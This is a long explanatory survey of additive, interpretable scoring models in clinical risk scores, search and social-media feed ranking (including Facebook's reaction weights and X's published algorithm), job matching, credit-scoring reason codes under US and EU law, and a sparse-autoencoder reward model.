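Doctors have long used additive models that are short enough to check by hand. One of the newer ones, 2HELPS2B, estimates the risk of seizures in hospital patients monitored by electroencephalogram (EEG). Its developers used Ustun and Rudin's method for learning whole-number scores. A patient gets one point for an earlier seizure, one for each of four EEG findings, and two for a fifth finding, brief rhythmic discharges. Scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 correspond to risks of about 5%, 12%, 27% and 50%.

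A doctor who doubts a result can quickly see how a mistake in the inputs would change it. For example, if someone recorded brief rhythmic discharges by mistake, correcting the record lowers a score of 3 to 1 and the risk from 50% to 12%. The addition is easy to check, but it takes an expert to judge whether the EEG contains those discharges.

Simple scores can also help create the patterns that later distort other models. APACHE II, which estimates the risk of death in intensive care, and SOFA, which measures organ failure, both have a creatinine cut-off at 3.5 mg/dL. Lengerich and colleagues found that observed risk in the newest intensive-care records peaks near that level, possibly because treatment changes there. APACHE II keeps assigning a higher risk as creatinine rises. Its scoring fits the recorded deaths less well than the EBM's curve, but it may be a better guide to how sick an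 untreated patient is.

Using a short score can also reduce accuracy. *Performance of machine learning versus the national early warning score* compared machine-learning models with NEWS, a points-based score that hospitals use to detect patients who are getting worse. The models raised fewer alerts per day than NEWS, except at the highest sensitivities.

### The FDA's test of independent review

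In the United States, a clinician's ability to check a recommendation helps determine how the law treats the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but the law exempts some software that advises health professionals. FDA's latest guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January 2026, is not binding. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript, lists four conditions for the exemption. The fourth is that the software must be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

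The exemption does not require an additive model. According to the National Law Review, developers should explain the software's inputs, methods, validation and limitations in plain language, and give enough information about the patient for a clinician to review the recommendation. An exact list of contributions would help with this, but the clinician also needs to know where the curves came from and whether they suit the patient.

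Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that FDA now considers time pressure under the fourth condition, because a clinician who has to act at once may be unable to review the basis of a recommendation. FDA has not defined which decisions are time-critical. One of its examples is software that predicts cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. FDA intends to enforce the device rules for such software if it predicts events in the next 24 hours, but not if it predicts long-term risk, even though the model could be the same exact sum in both cases.

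The exemption also excludes software that analyses medical images or signals. FDA treats a clinician's written description of a heart tracing as ordinary medical information, but it treats software that measures the tracing as a device. By the same reasoning, a 2HELPS2B calculator could qualify for the exemption if a neurologist enters the findings and the decision is not time-critical, but software that reads the EEG and adds up the same points would be a device.

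## Search, recommendation and feed ranking

A search engine or social media feed scores many items and sorts them, whereas a medical model usually scores one patient at a time. Users see only the order, so the usual question about a ranking is why one item came above another. An additive scorer makes it possible to answer that question exactly.

### Why one item ranks above another

Suppose a hotel search adds up contributions for relevance, distance and price.

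| Term | Hotel A | Hotel B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 1.2 | 0.9 | +0.3 |
| Distance | −0.3 | 0.4 | −0.7 |
| Price | 0.5 | −0.2 | +0.7 |
| Total | 1.4 | 1.1 | +0.3 |

Hotel A ranks higher by a margin of 0.3, which is exactly 0.3 − 0.7 + 0.7. The owner of hotel B can see how to overtake A, for example by cutting the price enough to raise B's price contribution by more than 0.3.

Ranking also removes two difficulties with additive scores. A constant moved from one curve to another cancels in the comparison, because both hotels receive it. The scale matters less, since converting log-odds to probabilities leaves the order unchanged.

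*A Mathematical Theory of Ranking* (Cheng, 2026) measures each term's influence on a pair as its share of the total absolute difference. For the two hotels the total is 1.7, so relevance has 18% of the influence, and distance and price have 41% each. Averaging these shares over many pairs shows which terms control a ranking, and comparing the averages before and after an update shows which terms have gained or lost influence. Cheng proves that no other rule divides a term's share in proportion when someone splits the term into parts.

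The proof uses absolute values, so it does not cover parts with opposite signs. If the developer splits the price difference of +0.7 into a room rate of +1.0 and fees of −0.3, price's combined share rises from 41% to 57%, although the ranking stays the same. The percentages therefore depend on how the developer defines the terms, even though the differences are exact.

When features interact, even the differences become ambiguous, because each feature's credit for the margin depends on which feature changes first, as in the earlier example of a model that multiplies two features. Cheng proves that the order doesn't matter only when the score is a sum of single-feature terms.

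### Google's ranking GAM

At Google, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Learning-to-Rank with Generalized Additive Models*, adapted the GAM to ranking. They first had to deal with features that describe the query or the user, such as the user's region. A separate curve for region adds the same amount to every item in the list, so it cancels and cannot affect the order. Their model uses such context to weight the item terms instead:

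score = w₁(context)·f₁(x₁) + w₂(context)·f₂(x₂) + …

Each context feature distributes a total weight of 1 among the item terms, and the model adds up the weights each term receives. With three context features, the weights in the hotel example could all be 1, which gives the earlier margin of +0.3. In a region where people care more about distance, the weights might be 0.75 for relevance, 1.5 for distance and 0.75 for price. The margin is then 0.225 − 1.05 + 0.525 = −0.3, and hotel B ranks higher. The score is still an exact sum, but an overseer has to check the weights as well as the curves.

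Zhuang and colleagues measured ranking quality by NDCG, which gives most weight to the top of the list and here runs from 0 to 100. On WEB30K, a public set of web searches with 136 features, their GAM scored 43.29 for the top five results when they trained it with a ranking loss, which rewards putting documents in the right order, and 33.55 when they trained it to predict each document's relevance grade. On data from the Chrome Web Store, adding context raised the score from 34.94 to 39.88.

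When the model was trained with the ranking loss, the features with the tallest curves tended to matter most to the order. Without that loss, the height of a curve was a poor guide to the feature's importance, because the model also had to distinguish between the many documents at the bottom of the list. In that case, an overseer who started with the tallest curves could spend time on features with little effect on what users see, even though every curve was exact.

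To make the model faster, Zhuang and colleagues replaced each curve with a few straight lines. The model then ran 17 to 23 times faster on the two public datasets. Its score hardly changed on Yahoo search data but fell from 43.29 to 41.90 on WEB30K. The straight lines fitted worst where data were sparse, and Zhuang and colleagues warn that documents there may be among the highest-ranked.

### Interactions and the gap to black-box rankers

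Their main comparison includes only GAMs, so it does not show how much accuracy a search engine would give up. Lucchese, Nardini and colleagues (2022), in *ILMART*, provide an estimate. They modified LambdaMART, a widely used black-box ranker made of boosted trees, so that it builds an additive model with a limited number of pairwise terms:

1. It trains trees that each use a single feature, until the ranking stops improving on validation data. Features that no tree has used drop out.
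2. It continues with very small trees that each split on two of the remaining features. Once these trees have used a set number of different pairs (50 in the experiments), it keeps the list of pairs and discards the trees.
3. It trains new trees, each restricted to one of the listed pairs, and adds them to the trees from the first step.

The table gives NDCG for the top ten results on WEB30K.

| Model | Pairwise terms | NDCG |
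|---|---|---|
| EBM | 0 | 45.66 |
| Google's ranking GAM | 0 | 45.73 |
| ILMART | 0 | 47.05 |
| EBM | 50 | 48.01 |
| ILMART | 46 | 49.55 |
| LambdaMART | No limit | Close to 52 |

ILMART with pairwise interactions closes about 60% of the gap between Google's GAM and LambdaMART, and the first few pairs bring most of the gain from interactions. Lucchese and colleagues still describe the remaining gap as marked. Showing the full model also takes 125 plots (79 curves and 46 heat maps).

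The EBM's result casts some doubt on the large benefit that Zhuang and colleagues found from a ranking loss. Lucchese and colleagues trained the EBM to predict relevance grades and used NDCG only to tune it, yet without feature pairs it performed almost as well as Google's GAM. Part of the ten-point difference in the earlier experiment may therefore come from how its models were built.

Neural rankers have since caught up with boosted trees and sometimes slightly overtaken them, according to *Is Interpretable Machine Learning Effective at Feature Selection for Neural Learning-to-Rank?* (Lyu, Roy and colleagues, 2024). The gap to the best available ranker may therefore be a little wider than in the table. The study also found that a neural ranker could reach its best performance with fewer than ten features per document if it chose different features for different documents, while a fixed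 selection needed about 30% of the features. Search data therefore contain many redundant features, and an additive ranker could probably use fewer of them. ILMART kept only 153 of the 699 features in the Yahoo data and ranked better than Google's GAM, which used them all.

### Facebook's weights for reactions

Large social media feeds use another kind of additive score. A black-box model predicts how likely a user is to like a post, comment on it or share it. A formula then multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

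score = w(like)·P(like) + w(comment)·P(comment) + …

In this hybrid design, the sum is exact and anyone with access can read the weights, but nobody can see how the model arrived at the probabilities.

Facebook's ranking weights became public in 2021 through internal documents disclosed by Frances Haugen, a former employee. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) traced how the company changed the value of emoji reactions.

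| Date | Angry reaction, in likes | Other emoji reactions, in likes |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 for "love" and "sad" |

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* stresses that Facebook gave the original weight to all five new reactions, not only anger. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, describe the point system behind "meaningful social interactions", the company's goal for the feed from 2018. A like earned 1 point, a reaction 5 and a significant comment 30. The company had little time to choose these values. CNN Business quotes an internal note from December 2017 about how to set the weights with rigorous research "in a little over one month".

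Two invented posts show the effect, using weights of 1 for a like, 5 for an angry reaction and 30 for a significant comment. A holiday photo has a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a significant comment, so it scores 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50. A divisive political post has a 5% chance of a like, a 10% chance of an angry reaction and a 3% chance of a significant comment, so it scores 0.05 + 0.50 + 0.90 = 1.45. If the weight on anger is cut to zero, the political post still scores 0.95 and ranks higher, because angry people also write comments.

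The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* quotes a Facebook staff member who warned early on of a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content". Knowing the weight was not enough to confirm this. Data scientists had to compare reactions with the content of posts, and in 2019 they confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

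The problem could easily have been missed in averages. In 2020, users clicked the angry reaction 429 million times a week, the "love" reaction 11 billion times and the like button 63 billion times. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have supplied less than 2% of the points from these three sources, but they mattered because they were concentrated on particular posts.

Readable weights made the weight on anger easy to correct, but the people who understood the problem did not have the authority to change it. One employee called a 2019 proposal an easy fix, with fewer policy concerns than trying to detect toxic comments. Facebook dropped a worldwide change at the last minute because it was reluctant to treat some emotions differently from others, and later that year it again left the weights alone. When it finally set the weight on anger to zero, its data scientists found that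 users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook did not change. The fault had lasted about three years, including at least nine months after staff had confirmed it.

Other faults were harder to see in the weights. Until 2020, a comment consisting of a single full stop counted as much as 15 likes, because the formula did not distinguish it from a real comment. Facebook also tried to suppress harmful posts by halving their scores, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few reached a billion, and half a billion was still enough to put a post at the top of the feed. Finding this fault required looking at the actual range of scores.

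A further term, "downstream MSI", raised a post's score if the model expected people to comment on it or share it further down a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that reducing the term for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Hagey and Horwitz report that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, did not want to extend the change to other topics if it reduced engagement. An undated internal Facebook document describes tests of similar changes that apply regardless of a post's topic, such as lowering the rank of posts that have already passed through two or more reshares.

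Employees may also have lacked a good way to examine how single posts were ranked. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* (Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues) lists among the released documents an employee's note titled "'Understand This Post's Ranking' — How I Miss Thee!", which suggests that the company had withdrawn a tool for this.

Outsiders noticed the effects but, without knowing the weights, could not identify the term responsible. In autumn 2018 the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, citing his company's own traffic, complained to Facebook that divisive posts did best. Polish political parties told Facebook's researchers that debate had become nastier, and one party's social media team estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from half to 80% because of the ranking change. Facebook had said publicly only that reactions counted "a little more than likes".

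### What X published in 2023 and 2026

In 2023, X, then called Twitter, published much of its recommendation code, including the weights it gave to predicted user actions. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 12 for a click on a profile and 13.5 for a reply.

People could use these numbers to predict how the feed would respond to their actions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* points out that predicted negative feedback, such as a click on "not interested in this tweet", had a high weight, so users could improve their feeds by giving such feedback. It also warns that people could use the weights to game the ranking.

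Such knowledge can become outdated quickly. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, cites a calculation that a reply is worth 27 retweets, but with the weights above it is worth 13.5 retweets, or 27 likes. The calculation may contain a mistake, or it may use an earlier version of the file, which Twitter revised soon after releasing it. The trade publication Social Media Today says the company never updated the code after that release. This overlooks the revision but seems right about the years that followed.

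The 2023 code also left out the trained models and their data. An outsider could see that the score included 13.5 times the predicted probability of a reply, but not why the model gave one user a high probability of replying to a post and another user a low one. If the model had learned that a user replies mostly to posts that make them angry, the published formula would show only a high reply probability for such a post.

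PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that X published a new version of the code on 20 January 2026 and promised another every four weeks. A transformer based on Grok, the language model of X's sister company xAI, now predicts users' actions. According to codepointer, in *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, the formula combines 18 predicted probabilities and one other measure. Four of the weights are negative, so a post that is likely to make the user block someone loses points. xAI's *X algorithm*, from the May 2026 release, still describes the final score as a weighted combination of predictions.

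The January release revealed less than the 2023 release in one respect. The code refers to each weight by name, but Glitchwire's *X open sources its algorithm again* notes that the exact values are missing. Outsiders can therefore tell that a predicted block lowers a post's score, but not how many likes would offset it. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* adds that X withheld the training data and the final version of the model.

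The published steps also show that the final score is not purely additive. Mintlify's *Scoring and Ranking* documents that the code adds an offset after computing the sum. The code then lowers the scores of further posts by the same author, and multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by a factor such as 0.7. Because of this multiplication, adding the same offset to every post can change their order. Suppose a post from a followed account has a sum of 1.0 and a post from an unfollowed account has a sum of 1.5. Without an offset, the unfollowed account's post scores 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05 and ranks first. With an offset of 1, it scores 2.5 × 0.7 = 1.75 and ranks below the followed account's post, which scores 2.0. The penalty for repeated authors also makes a post's score depend on which other posts are in the feed. An auditor who knew every weight but not these later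 steps could predict the wrong order.

### Recovering a formula from its rankings

Outsiders can sometimes work out an organisation's hidden scoring formula from the rankings it produces. In *Explaining Rankings with Hidden Group Bonuses*, Yan, Shetiya and colleagues (2026) studied rankings based on a weighted sum plus an undisclosed bonus for members of certain groups. In their example of university admissions, an applicant with 6.0 on the entrance test and 3.2 on the SAT ranks fourth out of eight, while one with 6.9 and 4.2 ranks seventh. Positive weights alone cannot produce this order, because the lower-ranked applicant did better on both tests. But if the entrance test counts double and the fourth-placed applicant gets a 5-point group bonus, that applicant totals 20.2 and the other 18.0, and the same formula explains all eight positions.

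With these weights, any bonus between 3.7 and 5.5 gives the same ranking, so the ranking does not determine the exact bonus. The general problem is NP-hard, but Yan and colleagues' software handled a real dataset of about 300,000 records with one or two groups. They suggest that auditors could use it to check whether an organisation follows a rule that everyone in a group must receive the same bonus. If no formula of this kind fits, the organisation may have broken the rule, or its score may contain interactions.

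This approach requires the inputs to the sum. A university's auditor may have applicants' test scores, but an outside researcher studying X or Facebook does not have the predicted probabilities that the weights multiply.

### Matching people to jobs

Job matching is a better fit for an additive score, because recruiters and applicants already think in terms such as skills and salary. *JobMatchAI* (Vyas, Chakraborty and Gupta, 2026) gives each job six scores between 0 and 1 and adds them using these weights: 0.35 for skills, 0.25 for experience, 0.15 for location, 0.10 each for salary and text similarity, and 0.05 for the company. A neural network supplies the text similarity score, which can change the total by at most 0.10. Users can see the factors for each job, move sliders to change the weights and watch the list reorder.

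Vyas and colleagues tested the system on civil-service jobs in New York. The additive step raised NDCG for the top ten results from 0.78 to 0.81, compared with 0.756 for an ordinary keyword search. The test had so few queries that a typical 95% interval was about 0.20 wide, so these differences could be due to chance. Twenty job seekers and employed professionals rated the explanations 4.17 out of 5 for helpfulness, but the study included no recruiters and no other system for comparison. Nobody has audited the system for bias against people with unusual careers.

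The written explanations, which a language model produces from the six scores, were less exact than the overall score. Vyas and colleagues checked 95 of them and found no unsupported claims, but only 67 named the factor that contributed most. For weaker matches, fewer than 60% did, because the model tended to focus on what was wrong with the match.

The largest problems arose before the contributions were summed. The software that reads résumés found only 12% of the skills in a labelled test set, although skills have the largest weight. An applicant could therefore get an exact account of a low skills score without learning that the software had missed most of their skills, unless they checked the extracted profile. The search stage returned 35% of the suitable jobs in its first 100 results, compared with 57% for keyword search. Jobs missed at this stage are never scored, so they have no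 contributions to inspect.

*Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals* (Chekin, Malyugin and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that shows recruiters named factors but does not report an additive total. A neural network rates each candidate on eight factors, such as job title, certifications and seniority, and recruiters can correct any rating. The recruiters' recorded values agreed with the network's in 888 of 927 cases, but the recruiters had seen the network's ratings first and had recorded values only for selected candidates. Agreement was lowest on seniority, at 86 of 120, probably because recruiters differ on who counts as "senior" or "mid-level".

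## Credit scoring under a duty to give reasons

Lenders have long scored applicants with additive scorecards. In the United States, a lender that turns someone down must by law give the main reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. A low score is not a sufficient reason under Regulation B, the federal rule quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B Adverse Action*. A lender that uses a scorecard can work out the reasons directly from the points.

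### From points to reasons

A scorecard sorts each feature into bands and gives each band a fixed number of points. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes the usual method. The developer compares how common each band is among defaulters and among other borrowers. If 20% of defaulters but only 5% of other borrowers used more than 80% of their credit limits, that band's weight of evidence is log(0.20 / 0.05), or 1.39. Multiplying this weight by a regression coefficient gives the band's contribution to the score.

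To find the reasons for a refusal, the lender compares the applicant's points for each feature with a baseline and ranks the shortfalls. The largest shortfalls become reason codes, standard phrases such as "number of collections". McBurnett, Turner and colleagues, in *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, describe points below the maximum as an industry standard. They work for Equifax, a credit bureau that sells a scoring model called NeuroDecision. The official US interpretation, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, describes two other baselines. One is the average points of applicants at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other is the average of all applicants. (CFPB is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator.)

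The choice can change which reason comes first. In this invented scorecard the pass mark is 150, and the numbers in brackets are the applicant's shortfalls.

| Feature | Applicant | Maximum | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 110 (50) | 72 (12) | 95 (35) |
| Share of credit limit in use | 35 | 80 (45) | 58 (23) | 65 (30) |
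| Age of credit file | 20 | 75 (55) | 22 (2) | 45 (25) |
| Total | 115 | 265 (150) | 152 (37) | 205 (90) |

The main reason for the applicant's denial depends on the comparison. It is the age of the credit file when the applicant is compared with the maximum score, credit use when compared with people who barely passed, and payment history when compared with all applicants. The model is exactly additive, and its terms are the same in all three comparisons. Points below the maximum measure how much room the applicant has to improve, while the comparison with people who barely passed shows what separated the applicant from an approval. Someone told that their file is too young can only wait, even though people who barely passed had files almost as young.

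The CFPB accepts either average as the baseline, and any other method that produces substantially similar results, so this lender could put either credit use or payment history first. The CFPB also considers more than four reasons unlikely to help an applicant. In a scorecard with dozens of features, the choice of baseline therefore affects which reasons the lender gives, as well as their order.

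### Reasons from boosted trees and neural networks

A boosted-tree model or a neural network doesn't assign separate points to each feature, so the lender has to choose an attribution method as well as a baseline. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, proposes Baseline Shapley, which works like SHAP but starts from one reference applicant instead of the average prediction. In an additive model, the result for each feature is exactly the applicant's shortfall in points from the reference applicant.

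The choice of reference group also affects the reasons given for a credit score. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated an applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of their revolving credit. They used the same model to compare this applicant with two groups. Delinquency was the main reason for the low score when the reference was a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed. The main reason became revolving credit use when the reference was passing applicants whose delinquency histories were more like the applicant's, and who used 27% of their credit on average.

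*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that common measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so checking faithfulness may not settle which list of reasons is better. Suppose a model refuses anyone with a bankruptcy or a recent default, and an applicant has both. A notice that lists only the bankruptcy does well on a measure of sufficiency, because the bankruptcy alone leads to a refusal, but badly on a measure of comprehensiveness, because the model would still refuse the applicant without the bankruptcy. An additive score with a pass mark has the same problem when either of two shortfalls would be enough for a refusal. Shanklin and colleagues also examined a bank's procedure based on Baseline Shapley and found that the form and purpose of the notices justify some of the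 procedure's choices but leave others open.

As part of a comparison of reasons from several models, McBurnett and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict default from the same 30 features as a NeuroDecision network, then used the regression's reasons to explain the network's scores. The two models' lists of reasons differed for 95% of consumers. For one consumer, the network's main reason was the number of collections, but the regression's was bankcard utilisation, which was not among the network's top four. The regression's exactly additive terms described its own scores, not the network's, so she could have paid down her cards without improving her score from the network.

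The 95% includes lists with the same reasons in a different order, so it does not show how often the main reason was wrong. In another test, 99.79% of the reasons from an unconstrained neural network differed in content or order from NeuroDecision's. But these are different scoring models, so their reasons should often differ. The paper doesn't test SHAP on an additive scorecard, so it cannot show how much accuracy a lender would lose by estimating the reasons instead of reading them directly from the scorecard.

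### Monotonicity constraints

The Equifax researchers object to unconstrained models mainly because some features move the score in the wrong direction. In one of their networks, a consumer's score rose as the total amount past due increased. They attribute this to correlations between features. A lender that accurately reported such a model's reasons could end up telling a refused applicant that they had too little overdue debt.

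A monotonicity constraint prevents this by letting the score move in only one direction as a feature increases. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, show a simple way to impose one. Their data include an external risk estimate, for which a higher value should mean lower risk. They replace it with overlapping conditions and do not allow negative weights:

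| Condition | Risk points |
|---|---|
| Below 64 | 0.782 |
| Below 71 | 0.748 |
| Below 76 | 0.595 |
| Below 81 | 0.768 |

An applicant with a value of 72 meets the last two conditions and gets 1.363 points. One with a value of 33 meets all four and gets 2.893. Everyone with a recorded value also gets the same constant. Lowering the value can only increase the number of conditions met, so it can never reduce the predicted risk.

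Neither additivity nor monotonicity implies the other. NeuroDecision is a neural network with monotonicity constraints. When McBurnett and colleagues applied SHAP to it, with every feature's best value as the baseline, all the contributions in their examples were negative, as one would want for a list of reasons. The constraint guarantees this result, because replacing a feature's best value with the applicant's can only lower the score, whatever order the features are replaced in. The negative contributions are therefore not evidence that SHAP is accurate.

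The constraint reduced predictive performance only slightly in their test on 45,000 customers of a European lender. XGBoost reached an AUROC of about 0.712 with 80 features, and NeuroDecision about 0.711 with 30. SHAP showed that XGBoost had raised one consumer's score for having high loan payments relative to income. This seems to be a fault in the model that SHAP revealed, though McBurnett and colleagues present it as a misleading explanation.

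They also claim that consumers who act on reasons from a properly constrained model will always improve their scores. This holds if only one feature changes, but one action can change several. For instance, opening a new card may reduce the share of credit in use but lower the average age of accounts. Chen and colleagues describe a similar conflict, in which a credit agency praises a consumer for low credit use and warns the same consumer about having fewer than five accounts.

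### Models that are only partly additive

Chen and colleagues wanted a model more flexible than a scorecard but still readable. Their two-layer additive risk model divides 23 features into ten groups, such as delinquency and length of credit history. Each group has its own small additive model, which predicts a probability of default. The main model multiplies these ten probabilities by weights, adds them up and converts the sum into a final probability.

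The sum over the groups is exact, but a feature's effect on the final score depends on the other features in its group. Adding 1 to a group's log-odds raises its probability from 50% to 73% if the log-odds were 0, but only from 88% to 95% if they were 2.

Chen and colleagues tested the two-layer model on about 10,000 home-equity credit applications from FICO, which sells credit scores. Its AUROC was 0.806, compared with 0.805 for a single-layer version that is fully additive and 0.800 for XGBoost with the same banded features. The second layer made the model easier to navigate but barely improved its accuracy on these data.

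The method explains a prediction by picking the two groups with the largest contributions and then the two largest factors within each. For one applicant with a 95.2% predicted risk, two of the four factors came from the same feature, an average account age of 48 months or less and one of 69 months or less. The method can also miss a large factor in a third group, so the list of reasons may not be useful even though the contributions are calculated exactly.

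*Creating Palatable Local Score Explanations for Tree-Segmented Generalized Additive Models* (Fahner, 2025) describes FICO's approach, the tree-segmented GAM. A small decision tree sorts applicants into segments, and each segment has its own GAM. This allows some interactions. For example, the effect of credit use can differ between people with and without a missed payment. But Fahner notes that the contributions are no longer additive, because the feature that assigns someone to a segment also determines which curves apply to them.

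He splits the score into a part from the segment and a part from the GAM within it. The GAM's part comes directly from its curves, while SHAP divides the segment's part among the features used in the tree. The contributions add up to the score, but some depend on SHAP's allocation rule. FICO says that converting a machine-learned model into a segmented scorecard often brings a significant gain over its traditional methods, but it gives no figures.

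### What the law requires

In the United States, the reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender cannot leave out a factor that was a principal reason. But the CFPB does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice can list "length of residence" without saying that it was too short. Lenders must therefore name the right factors, but they need not give each factor's exact contribution. The CFPB's suggested methods for selecting reasons still require a score for each factor, which a scorecard has and a boosted-tree model lacks until someone chooses an attribution method.

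The CFPB also issued two circulars on this subject. One covered credit decisions based on complex algorithms, and the other covered whether lenders using such algorithms could rely on the reasons in the CFPB's sample forms when those reasons were inaccurate or not specific (CFPB, 2023). The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The regulation and its official interpretation still apply, and the National Consumer Law Center advises lawyers on how to use the withdrawn documents in court (NCLC, 2025).

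European law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. An expert appointed by a Vienna court wanted the credit assessment company to disclose her data, the formula, her value for each factor and the ranges that received the same value. For an additive scorecard, this would be enough to recalculate the score.

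The Court of Justice ruled that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in a concise and intelligible way. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. The Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. A scorecard makes this easy to calculate. The applicant in the earlier example needs 35 more points and could gain up to 45 by using less credit. But a lender could also calculate this for a black box by changing the inputs and running it again. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

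The EU AI Act's human oversight requirements, described earlier, will cover credit scoring from 2 December 2027 under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the main elements of that decision. The EU AI Act page for *Article 86* lists a start date of 2 August 2026. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that the 2026 regulation does not change the dates of obligations it does not address, so Article 86 should already apply. But how far it applies before December 2027 is uncertain, because the regulation also postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk.

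None of these laws requires an exactly additive model, and neither does FDA's test for medical software. But the European ruling seems to exclude explanations taken from a substitute model, because the explanation has to cover the procedure the company actually applied.

### Compliant letters and successful challenges

It is much easier to show that exact reasons help lenders write compliant letters than that they help applicants win disputes. None of the studies above followed real applicants to see whether they found errors in their files, got refusals overturned or caused a lender to correct its model. If a letter lists a few factors without their points, the applicant also cannot tell whether the reasons came from a scorecard or from SHAP. Such a letter can still prompt the applicant to check their credit file for a wrong entry if it names the right factor.

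CK's case shows how hard a challenge can be when the explanation is poor. The credit assessment company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the score it disclosed suggested very good credit, yet the assessment behind the refusal had found her not creditworthy. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the company had not explained enough, but the city authority responsible for enforcement rejected her application to enforce the ruling. The case reached the Court of Justice in 2022. In 2025 the Court confirmed her right to an explanation but did not decide whether the company had assessed her credit correctly.

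## Additive scores built on features learned by neural networks

A scorecard starts from columns that already have names, such as income or age. A photograph or an essay has no such columns, so a hybrid design lets a neural network turn the input into features, and adds up those:

score = b + w₁·z₁(input) + w₂·z₂(input) + …

Each z is a number the network computes, and each w is a fixed weight. This sum is as exact as a scorecard's. But usually nobody chose what z₁ responds to, so someone has to label it by looking at examples, and the label may be wrong.

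Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, treat the correctness of a feature's contribution and the correctness of its label as separate conditions. The contribution is right if it predicts how the output changes when someone changes the feature, and the label is right if it accurately describes what the feature encodes. In a hybrid, each feature's contribution is exact, but its label is an estimate. For example, if a feature labelled "sports" also encodes a person's gender, its contribution of +0.6 can be exactly correct and still mislead anyone who takes it for an effect of sports.

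### A reward model with 65,536 features

Most reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, output a single number with no explanation. Some earlier designs predicted separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity, then combined them in a weighted sum. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) object that these designs need costly human ratings for every quality, and that each predicted rating is still opaque.

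Their own model, SARM, gets its features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites another network's internal activity as many features, few of them active at once. They build it as follows:

1. They run 50 million passages of ordinary text through a Llama 3 language model, record the activity halfway up the network at the end of each passage, and train the SAE to reconstruct it. For the larger of their two Llama models, the SAE has 65,536 features and keeps at most 192 of them active.
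2. They discard the upper half of the language model and give each feature a weight. The reward is the sum of each feature's activation times its weight, Σ z·w.
3. They train on about 80,000 pairs of answers, pushing the reward of the preferred answer above that of the other. The part of the SAE that computes the features stays frozen, but the weights and the layers beneath it continue to change.
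4. They run the finished model on other texts, collect those that activate each feature, and have the language model GPT-4o write a label.

RewardBench 2 tests how well reward models pick the better answer. The table compares SARM with models from 2024 and 2025. "Ties" covers questions with several equally good answers.

| Model | Parameters | Overall | Safety | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARM, larger version | 4.3 billion | 73.6 | 91.3 | 79.6 |
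| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2 | 27 billion | 72.5 | 92.2 | 76.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | Not public | 72.3 | 87.3 | 85.4 |
| Skywork-Llama | 7.5 billion | 71.8 | 94.2 | 71.7 |
| SARM, smaller version | 2.7 billion | 64.2 | 87.3 | 55.6 |

The larger SARM had the best overall score in the comparison, so the readable last step did not obviously reduce accuracy. Its lead over Skywork comes mostly from ties, and it did slightly worse on safety and factual accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained SAE with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4, so the SAE's features help to predict preferences. But the version with the random layer was also an exact weighted sum, so knowing that a sum is exact tells a reader little about what the features mean.

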